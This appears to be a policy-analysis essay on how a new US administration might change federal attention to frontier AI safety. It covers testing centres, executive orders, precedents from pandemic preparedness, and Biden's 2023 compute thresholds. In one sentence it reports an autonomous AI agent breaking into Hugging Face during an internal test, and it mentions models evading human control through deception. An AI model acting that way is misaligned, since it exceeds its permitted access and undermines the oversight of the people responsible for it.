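# Will a new US administration pay more or less attention to frontier AI safety?

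## What counts as federal attention to frontier AI safety

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 they included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from such models. The US federal government began to pursue this work seriously in 2023 under President Joe Biden, dropped much of it when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and resumed part of it in 2026. The next administration takes office in January 2029. Whether it pays more or less attention to frontier AI safety depends partly on what counts as attention.

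The clearest official list of the severe risks is in an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, that Biden signed in October 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), gives three examples in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model might make it much easier for people without expertise to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control through deception or concealment. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

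With weapons and hacking, the usual worry is that a model will give someone who wants to do harm the skill to do it. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, but the categories overlap, and one incident was both a cyberattack and a failure of control. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test.

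### Who can do what

Inside the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council and the National Cyber Director draft orders and settle disputes between departments. They don't regulate companies, but they often decide what the government does. In 2026, the government blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the outcome came from a contest among people who had influence with the president, and the government's own model testers had little influence on it.

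Those testers work at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The Biden administration founded their office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has been the government's testing centre for frontier models under all three names. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They cannot compel a company to do anything. Another part of Commerce administers export controls, which are legally binding.

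The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, handles the classified work. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, its director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian networks, and its directives bind federal agencies but not AI companies. The Energy Department contributes its national laboratories, which have supercomputers and expertise in nuclear weapons. Congress controls funding, passes laws, and can call officials and executives to testify, but it does not test models itself.

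Without Congress, a president can sign and revoke orders, choose agency heads, and negotiate voluntary agreements with companies. A successor can undo all of this just as easily. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those he had revoked.

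New money requires an act of Congress. Trump's order relies on funds that Congress had already appropriated, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell how agencies would pay for some of the new work, such as a Treasury clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Permanent offices also need a statute. The testing centre exists because two administrations chose to have one. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the centre into law. Whether overriding state law, or preemption, also requires Congress is disputed. The office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, maintains that only Congress can set a national framework that overrides state law.

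The division is clearest for binding duties, because imposing a general duty on developers takes an act of Congress. In the June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), Trump invited developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and he expressly declined to authorise any mandatory licensing. In November two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that keeps the order's agency, the NSA, and its 30-day period but makes access mandatory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The NSA could extend the review by another 30 days, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

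The line is less clear than this suggests, because older statutes already give presidents powers they can use on AI. The administration restricted a developer without any new law when it used export controls against Mythos and Fable. Voluntary schemes can also become binding in practice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), written by the law firm Ropes & Gray for its clients, warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the review windows and the "trusted partners" tier.

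### Six measures

We can only infer a government's attention from what officials and legislators do. Six kinds of action leave enough of a public record to track from one administration to the next.

| Measure | What a rise looks like | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential orders in force | Agencies receive tasks on severe risks | President |
| Money, staff and leadership of the testing centre | A larger budget, more evaluators, a permanent director | Congress for money; the administration for people |
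| Access to models before release | More developers hand over unreleased models, or do so earlier | Agencies and developers by agreement; Congress by law |
| Published evaluations and guidance | More test results and technical advice that outsiders can read | Agencies and the White House |
| Binding duties on developers | Compulsory tests, audits or incident reports | Congress; the president under existing statutes |
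| Hearings, bills and laws on frontier risk | Committees investigate, and bills pass | Congress, with the president's signature or veto on laws |

Each of these signs of attention can mislead. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* explains. The order is about AI and is in force, but changing the term does not protect anyone. Bills are even easier to produce, since a single member can introduce one, and a long list of them may produce no law.

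Funding is harder to fake than other signs of attention. When the testing centre's first renaming was expected, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) suggested that the resources the administration gave NIST would show its priorities better than the name would. By late 2026 the centre's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News.

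Access varies in quality as well as quantity. Developers often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This matters because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have complied. The number of agreements doesn't reflect the quality of access or whether anyone with authority acts on the results.

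The measures can also move in opposite directions. In the middle of 2026, the government's access to models increased while it published less about them. In May the testing centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major US frontier developer now took part in voluntary testing before release, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the new order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that testing continued internally. The halt was apparently not total, since NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company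 Z.ai released on 16 June. The White House also held back its framework for voluntary testing, which it finished in August and had still not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

An observer using any one of these six measures alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Combining them into a single score would not help much, because there is no obvious way to decide how much, for example, a published evaluation should count relative to a new agreement with a developer.

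### Safety, competitiveness and security

Officials interested in the same models may describe them quite differently. In the safety frame, advanced AI is mainly a source of harm to prevent. Biden put safety and security first among the eight principles in his executive order, and under that heading he called for AI systems to be tested before use.

In the competitiveness frame, AI is mainly a race, above all with China, that regulation could cause the US to lose. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, used this frame in June 2025 when he renamed the testing centre. He complained in the Commerce Department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

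In the security frame, AI risks are threats to national security, such as hacking or weapons, so intelligence and defence agencies have a natural claim to responsibility for them. The Congressional Research Service sees Trump's June 2026 order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety (such as aligning systems with human values) to AI security (such as protecting systems from cyberattack).

The choice of frame affects which risks officials look at. Biden's definition included evasion of human control. Under Trump's order, whether a model is "covered" depends only on its cyber capability. NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, as examples of the "demonstrable risks" on which the testing centre will focus. Under a separate presidential memorandum of June 2026, national security agencies are asked to make sure that the AI they adopt is steerable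 and controllable, but that concerns the government's own tools. Federal attention could therefore rise steeply under the security frame while loss of control, one of the three severe risks, received little of it.

In practice, the frames mix. Trump began the June order by praising his own "slashing" of bureaucratic constraints, and a few lines later mentioned the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI brings.

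### What attention leaves out

For the six measures, an action counts only if it addresses severe harm from the most capable models. Much political interest in AI is about other things. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's survey, has separate headings for data centres, frontier model safety, cybersecurity and workers' welfare. A senator who wants data centres to pay for their own electricity, or a parent who wants limits on chatbots for children, may care a great deal about AI without thinking about biological weapons. Even Biden's order was mostly about other issues, and its eight principles include workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Chip export controls are a borderline case because they restrict who gets the hardware, which affects the race with China more directly than the danger from a model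 that an American company has already built.

Attention is also distinct from strictness. Trump's June order assigned an intelligence agency to work on frontier models but disclaimed any licensing power in the same section, so it showed high attention and little compulsion. The block on Mythos and Fable was strict, yet the government's best-qualified testers had only a marginal role in the decision. A future president might publish excellent evaluations without imposing any duties, or impose duties that nobody is competent to check.

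More attention is not always better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. When the White House asked the testing centre to report to it informally in the autumn of 2026, some critics feared political interference with its findings, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen.

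### The baseline and the counterfactual

Comparing attention before and after a new president takes office doesn't isolate the president's effect, because models keep getting more capable in the meantime. If attention is higher in 2029 than in 2026, the new president may be the reason, or the models may have become so alarming that any president would have reacted.

A little notation helps. Let A(p, t) stand for the attention that the government pays at date t with president p in office. The simple comparison then splits into two parts:

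A(new, 2029) − A(old, 2026) = [A(new, 2029) − A(old, 2029)] + [A(old, 2029) − A(old, 2026)]

The first bracket is the effect of the president. The second is everything that would have happened anyway, including stronger models, accidents and pressure from Congress. We can observe only the left-hand side, because nobody will see what the old president would have done in 2029.

The second bracket can be large. Between early 2025 and June 2026, the Trump administration went from a hands-off policy to classified testing of frontier models, without a change of administration. The Journal's reporters attributed the upheaval to powerful models such as Mythos. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that he expected quiet periods to end when capabilities increase, something frightening happens, and the government acts.

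The effect of a new administration is easier to isolate over short intervals. Models did not become noticeably more or less dangerous on 20 January 2025, so the revocation of Biden's AI executive order that day was almost certainly due to the change of president. But a comparison over days captures only what a president can change that quickly. Budgets and statutes take longer, and the models also change in that time, which makes the administration's effect harder to isolate.

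A forecast for 2029 therefore needs a fixed starting date. If the next president left all six measures where they stood in December 2026, federal attention would be higher than in spring 2025, before the June order and the wider testing agreements, but no higher than in December 2026. December 2026 is the more useful baseline because it is the latest date for which there is a record. However, using it could mean crediting the new president with changes made before inauguration. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for new oversight and a reworked bill on frontier models. If such a bill became law in 2027 or 2028, attention would already be higher when the new president took office.

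It is also better to compare the people who could plausibly win in 2028 with one another, assuming each would face the same models, Congress and recent accidents. There is little point in asking what Trump would have done in 2029, because the Constitution bars him from winning a third term. All the plausible winners could well pay more attention than the government did in December 2026, and the choice between them could well still matter a great deal.

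## How changes of president affected AI policy and other catastrophic risks before 2023

Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama in January 2017, and Joe Biden succeeded Trump in January 2021. Neither transition changed federal AI policy much, and that policy barely dealt with severe risks at the time. Pandemic preparedness changed more. A small White House team worked on it under Obama, Trump's national security adviser disbanded the team, and Biden restored it.

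### AI policy from 2016 to 2022

Obama's Office of Science and Technology Policy held workshops on AI in 2016, including one in June on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for public comments. In October, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across departments, followed with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report was largely about regulation, research, jobs and fairness. It also discussed the fear that machines might become far more intelligent than people and escape human control, with extinction as the worst outcome. But the council expected general AI (a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks) to be decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about such systems "should have little impact on current policy".

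Its reasoning was that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: fix the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on later ones. This works if there is plenty of time and today's small problems resemble the larger ones to come. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, still called the result very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), and quoted the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

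The report was not binding, so Trump had nothing to revoke when he took office. But the science office shrank from more than 100 people under Obama to fewer than 50 in 2017, and it had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, handled much of its technology policy as deputy chief technology officer. He returned as the office's director in Trump's second term. White House interest in AI grew in May 2018, when the administration held a summit with companies and set up a committee of senior officials on AI. China had announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

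Trump signed two executive orders on AI. Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", of February 2019, directed agencies to prioritize AI research, share data and computing power, and train workers. It also directed NIST to plan for technical standards and the White House budget office to write guidance for regulators that would reduce barriers to using AI. Order 13960, of December 2020, set nine principles for civilian agencies' own use of AI, including that systems should be safe, secure and accountable. It required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and to be able to switch off systems that performed in unintended ways. Neither order covered weapons or companies losing control of their models.

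The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Trump had vetoed the bill over unrelated provisions, but both parties in Congress voted to override him. The act created a coordinating office in the White House and required NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. In 2018, Congress had set up the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The commission began work under Trump and delivered its final report to Biden in March 2021. It warned that the US was unprepared to compete with China and called for annual non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026.

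Biden left both of Trump's AI orders in force, although in his first five months he revoked 14 of Trump's orders on the administrative state alone, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024). Lynne Parker, the first director of the new AI office, started in the last days of Trump's term and stayed until August 2022. Biden's main statement on AI in this period, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, set out five non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination, privacy and the right to reach a human being. Three days later, his Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, continuing the rivalry that had driven Trump's policy.

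AI was barely partisan in these years because hardly anyone had a stake in AI policy. No federal rule imposed costs on developers, few voters had used a chatbot, and both parties wanted to stay ahead of China. By the six kinds of action set out earlier, federal attention to frontier AI safety was close to zero under all three presidents. The government had no testing centre and no access to unreleased models, and it placed no binding duties on developers. The lack of conflict over AI in the 2021 handover is therefore weak evidence about a handover in which developers, voters and intelligence agencies all have a stake.

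### The pandemic team that Trump merged and Biden restored

Pandemic preparedness is a closer comparison to frontier AI safety than early AI policy is. Both concern rare and severe harm, depend on a few experts who can get several departments to work together, and have successes that are hard to see. They differ in that large health agencies remain in place when the White House loses interest, and no industry is racing to build more dangerous viruses for profit.

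The National Security Council gained a directorate for global health security and biodefence in 2014, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved*. John Bolton broke up the directorate in May 2018, about 16 months after the change of president and soon after he became national security adviser. Its senior director, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left. The Press Herald reported that two of its members joined a unit on weapons of mass destruction and that another official's position moved to a unit on international organisations.

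The people involved still disagree about the effect of this reorganization. J. Stephen Morrison, a health policy specialist at a Washington think tank, noted in *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (2018) that the administration dissolved Ziemer's post the day after the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an Ebola outbreak. The Washington Post, quoted in KFF's *Elimination Of NSC Global Health Security Office*, reported that no senior official was now focused solely on global health security. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, countered in the Hudson Institute's *No, the White House Didn't Dissolve Its Pandemic Response Office* that three overlapping directorates had become one stronger one. He also maintained that nobody lost a job, according to The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*. In The Hill's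 *Bolton defends decision to shutter NSC pandemic office*, Bolton credited the remaining experts with handling the Ebola outbreak of 2018 and 2019.

Both accounts fit the staff list. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* (2019) shows three directors at the council in January 2019 who worked on medical preparedness, biological threats and global health. The senior director above two of them, Tim Morrison, was also responsible for weapons of mass destruction. The council had therefore kept much of its expertise but no longer had a senior official who worked only on these issues. In September 2018 the White House also issued the National Biodefense Strategy that Congress had demanded, about a year late, along with a presidential memorandum on carrying it out.

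Biden restored the directorate on his first day in office. By then Covid-19 had killed about 400,000 Americans, so any president might have done the same.

### What a statute protected

In December 2022 Congress tried to make the next arrangement last by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in law. Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, had written the bill together. Estimates of the office's staff under Biden vary. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 in 2024, Time magazine gave 18 in January 2025, and one of the office's two former leaders, writing for Think Global Health, gave more than 20.

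More than half the staff of the White House pandemic office were due to leave by Inauguration Day, according to the Time report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Pandemic Office Loses Half Its Staff* (2025). Trump's administration inherited six people. By March 2025 one was left, and by the end of June there were none. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, joined the National Security Council and resigned in July. Early reports, such as CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office*, had mistakenly said that Trump chose him to run the office. The office stayed empty for about a year, until the administration, faced with Ebola, measles and hantavirus outbreaks, appointed Sara Brenner to lead it in July 2026. On 30 November it made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, and she may no longer lead the pandemic office.

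Trump could not abolish the office, because Congress had created it. His order of 20 January 2025 on the structure of the National Security Council gave the office's director a seat on the council, but the post was vacant. The law that created the office had also given it no budget. Brenda Goodman's CNN article *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* reported that Paul Friedrichs, the office's first director, estimated its full cost at $6.8 million a year, which Congress never appropriated. The staff were on loan from other agencies, which still paid them and could take them back. The White House removed the office's pages from its website, and the remaining work moved to the National Security Council, whose records are much harder for the public to obtain.

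The statute did keep the post open. The directorate that Bolton merged had no statute, and it returned only after 32 months, a pandemic and a change of president. The office got a leader again under the same president who had let it empty, although one leader is far from a full staff, and the outbreaks may have mattered more than the law. Supporters of the House bill to write the AI testing centre into law could conclude that a legal mandate mainly preserves an office's name unless it comes with dedicated funding, permanent employees and a director who must be appointed.

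Staff turnover can also keep a president's written orders from being carried out. In 2025, Trump signed an order restricting research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for new guidelines. More than a year later, the guidelines had not appeared, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the people working on them.

### How long orders and agencies last

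Political scientists have studied much larger samples than this, though with cruder measures. Sharece Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, followed executive orders issued from 1937 onwards to see which ones later presidents revoked. She used survival analysis to estimate how an order's chance of being revoked at each moment depended on its features and on changing circumstances. Presidents revoked orders sooner when their politics were far from the signer's. The pattern is weaker without the more than 360 obsolete orders that Ronald Reagan revoked at once in 1986.

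*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on Thrower's work, reports that presidents later revoked 31 per cent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some overlap. Presidents changed fewer orders when they faced a hostile Congress or a disapproving public. The manuscript also reports that, in their first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Those are roughly 7, 3 and 4 per cent of the 364 orders Clinton signed, the 291 Bush signed and the 276 Obama signed.

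In the first year of his second term, Trump revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders, nearly two-thirds, according to The Washington Times (2026). Biden's main AI order was among them. A forecast based on earlier handovers would have badly underestimated the risk to it. It is unknown whether 2025 was an exception or the start of a new norm, and the answer matters a great deal for Trump's own AI orders.

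New presidents reverse some policies every time the White House changes party. According to the Congressional Research Service, Clinton, Bush and Obama each reversed their predecessor's policy on what federal contractors must tell workers about unions within weeks of taking office. AI policy did not follow this pattern in 2021, but it began to look more like it in 2025.

These revocation rates are also an imperfect guide to AI policy because they cover orders on every subject, including many routine ones. An order can stop mattering without being revoked, as the missed deadlines on pathogen research show. It may also have effects that outlast its revocation, since people can still use a testing guide that NIST has already published.

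David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) is the main source on agency closures. It uses the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and finds that 251 of them had closed by 1997 (59 per cent, although the paper prints 62). An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 closures among 421 agencies, but it left out every agency that both opened and closed between 1923 and 1973.

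Lewis then estimated what raised an agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived so far. His model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is the ordinary risk at age t, each x is a circumstance that is present or absent, and each β measures how much that circumstance matters. For a president of a different party from the one who was in office when the agency began, β is 0.52. Since exp(0.52) is about 1.7, such a president raises the yearly risk by about 67 per cent. For creation by statute, β is −0.73, which cuts the risk by about half. Together the two roughly cancel, so an agency with a statute and an unfriendly president is about as safe as one with no statute and a friendly president. The risk was highest when one party had created the agency while it controlled the White House and Congress and the other party then won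 control of both. That combination more than tripled it.

The underlying risk is smaller than the percentages make it sound. Across the roughly 6,550 agency-years in Lewis's data, an average agency had a little under a 4 per cent chance of ending in any one year. Ignoring the other factors in the model, the chance of ending during a four-year term works out at about 11 per cent under a friendly president and 18 per cent under an unfriendly one.

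Formal closure is the wrong measure for this subject, though. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. By that rule, the pandemic office never ended, even when it had no staff, and the AI testing centre has survived its name changes. Libgober (2020) considers such definitions the main difficulty in the debate about whether agencies last. Lewis also excluded offices too small to appear in the manual, and small offices inside larger bodies, like the testing centre within NIST, may be easier to deprive of resources than to close.

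An agency does not necessarily become safer from closure as it ages. The economist Anthony Downs proposed in the 1960s that the older a bureau is, the more likely it is to survive. *Political Learning from Rare Events* presents a model in which the risk of closure can rise before it falls, because politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn about it. The testing centre, founded in 2023, will still be young in 2029.

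### How issues gain and lose attention

Downs is better known for *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on why the public loses interest in problems. It describes a cycle that begins when a dramatic event alarms people about a problem experts have long known about. People become enthusiastic about solving it, then realise the cost, gradually lose interest and turn to another issue. The last stage differs from the start because programmes founded during the alarm often still exist. Downs used the environment as his example and gave no statistics.

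Attention to pandemics has followed this pattern closely. Ebola led to the creation of the directorate, which Bolton merged in a quieter period, and Covid-19 led to the creation of the statutory office, which lost its staff once the emergency was over. Attention to AI may well follow a different course. Downs assumed that a problem changes little while people's interest in it rises and falls, but developers release more capable AI models every few months, and each release can renew people's alarm. But Downs also expected interest to fade fastest when most people do not suffer from the problem and powerful groups benefit from its causes, and both could be true of frontier AI between accidents.

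The political scientist John Kingdon studied officials for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He conducted 247 interviews in Washington between 1976 and 1979, mostly with people who worked on health and transport, and added 23 case studies. He concluded that government takes up an issue when three things that usually develop separately are present at once: a problem that people recognise, a solution that specialists have already worked out, and favourable political conditions. A new administration is one of the most common sources of those conditions, and a disaster can also create an opportunity by drawing attention to a problem. The opportunity soon passes, so people who have a proposal ready tend to get their way.

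Kingdon's account explains the timing of the pandemic office better than what happened to it later. It suggests that a new president in 2029 will find it easier to act on AI than one in mid-term, but this opening would help people who want to dismantle a programme as much as people who want to build one. His evidence also comes from two long-established areas of domestic policy that involved no classified information and no technology that changed much during his interviews.

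### The base rates, and how few cases they rest on

Very few cases show whether a new president pays more or less attention to a catastrophic risk. Pandemic preparedness went through three changes of president between 2017 and 2025. White House attention fell after two of them and rose after the other. AI policy adds a dip in staff in 2017, continuity in 2021 and the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Because the same three elections produced both sets of changes, they count as three observations rather than six. If each handover had the same independent chance of a decline, and every value of that chance were equally plausible beforehand, two declines in three would be compatible with a chance of anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent.

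Even that range is too generous. Attention fell both times a Republican replaced a Democrat, but both times the Republican was Donald Trump, so we can't tell the effect of his party from the effect of Trump himself. The only rise came during a pandemic. All three changes were also between parties, so there will be no recent case to compare if a Republican wins in 2028. The last time one elected president handed over to another from his own party was in January 1989, when George H. W. Bush followed Reagan.

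## The Biden administration builds a frontier safety programme, 2023 to January 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published eight weeks earlier, hardly touched on weapons, hacking or loss of control. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that dealt with all three, and by late 2024 government scientists were testing new models before their public release.

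In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what was coming in AI. Levy, in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024), traces the executive order to the shock that ChatGPT caused. Biden's own first worries seem to have been fakery and fraud. In *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, says that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and knew that software could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. At Camp David Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Aides tell such stories on the eve of a signing to show that the president is engaged, so they are weak evidence of his motives. Biden's view that the government had acted too late on social media is probably better evidence, because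 it explains why he moved quickly on AI.

Reed and Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, pushed the work from inside the White House, and Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department received most of the frontier tasks. Barack Obama sought the views of company leaders, academics and advocacy groups for the administration, an aide told Good Morning America. Labour and civil rights groups pressed for attention to existing harms, which helps explain why so much of the order covers subjects other than frontier safety.

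The administration's interest in severe risks came partly from specialists who had joined before ChatGPT's release. Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from the same centre, who became Biden's special adviser on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), almost all of the centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, alleged in 2024 that large AI companies were using such appointments to steer policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner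 conceded that the ties did not show donors dictating anyone's views. But a few people who had already developed ideas about frontier risk had access when the president started asking for such ideas, much as Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict.

### The voluntary commitments

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Meta and Inflection. The eight pledges covered subjects from watermarks to cancer research. Those relevant to severe harm are in the first half of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

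The companies promised to "red-team" new models before release, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous abilities and flaws. They would check whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, and whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, control physical systems or copy itself. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, so anyone who steals them has in effect stolen the model, and the companies promised to guard the weights they had not released.

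Pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, singled out this explicit focus on frontier models as notable. The wording also meant that the red-teaming pledge covered none of the models people were then using.

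Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed on 12 September. Few of them were near the frontier, and under the July wording most would have had nothing to test for years. For these companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore instead covered any model more powerful than the best one the same company had already made.

The commitments were not enforceable. They called for outside scrutiny but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (Fortune, 2023). Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The White House agreed, describing the September round as a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments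 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and promising both an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force.

### The frontier provisions of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long, and the binding part that concerns frontier developers takes up about one page.

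Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report on a continuing basis what training they were doing or planning, how they protected it against sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests and explain what they had done to fix the problems. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

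NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report only the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Developers did not have to pass a test or get permission to release a model at any stage.

Nobody could say in advance which models would be dangerous, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in until Commerce worked out something better. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual additions or multiplications), or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do at the precision then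 common in training.

Dividing one threshold by the other shows how they fit together:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, such a cluster would need about four weeks to reach the threshold.

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses public information about hardware and training time to estimate how much computation models were trained with. It estimates that training GPT-4, the best-known frontier model when Biden signed the order, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Its estimate for Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is about 4.6 × 10²⁶, or 4.6 times the threshold. On the same cluster at full speed, training GPT-4 would have taken a little over two days and training Grok-3 about 53. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, four weeks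 after Trump revoked the order, but the duty covered planned and continuing training, so it would have applied to Grok-3 while the order was in force.

The biological threshold was much easier to cross. The start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model, in June 2024 and reported using about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, to train the largest version.

Biden used other powers for some of the remaining provisions. Under an emergency-powers statute, he told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Agencies that funded life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, to guard against someone ordering the parts of a pathogen. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could contribute to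 nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Executive Office of the President also had the Homeland Security Department study which models posed such risks and recommend how to regulate them.

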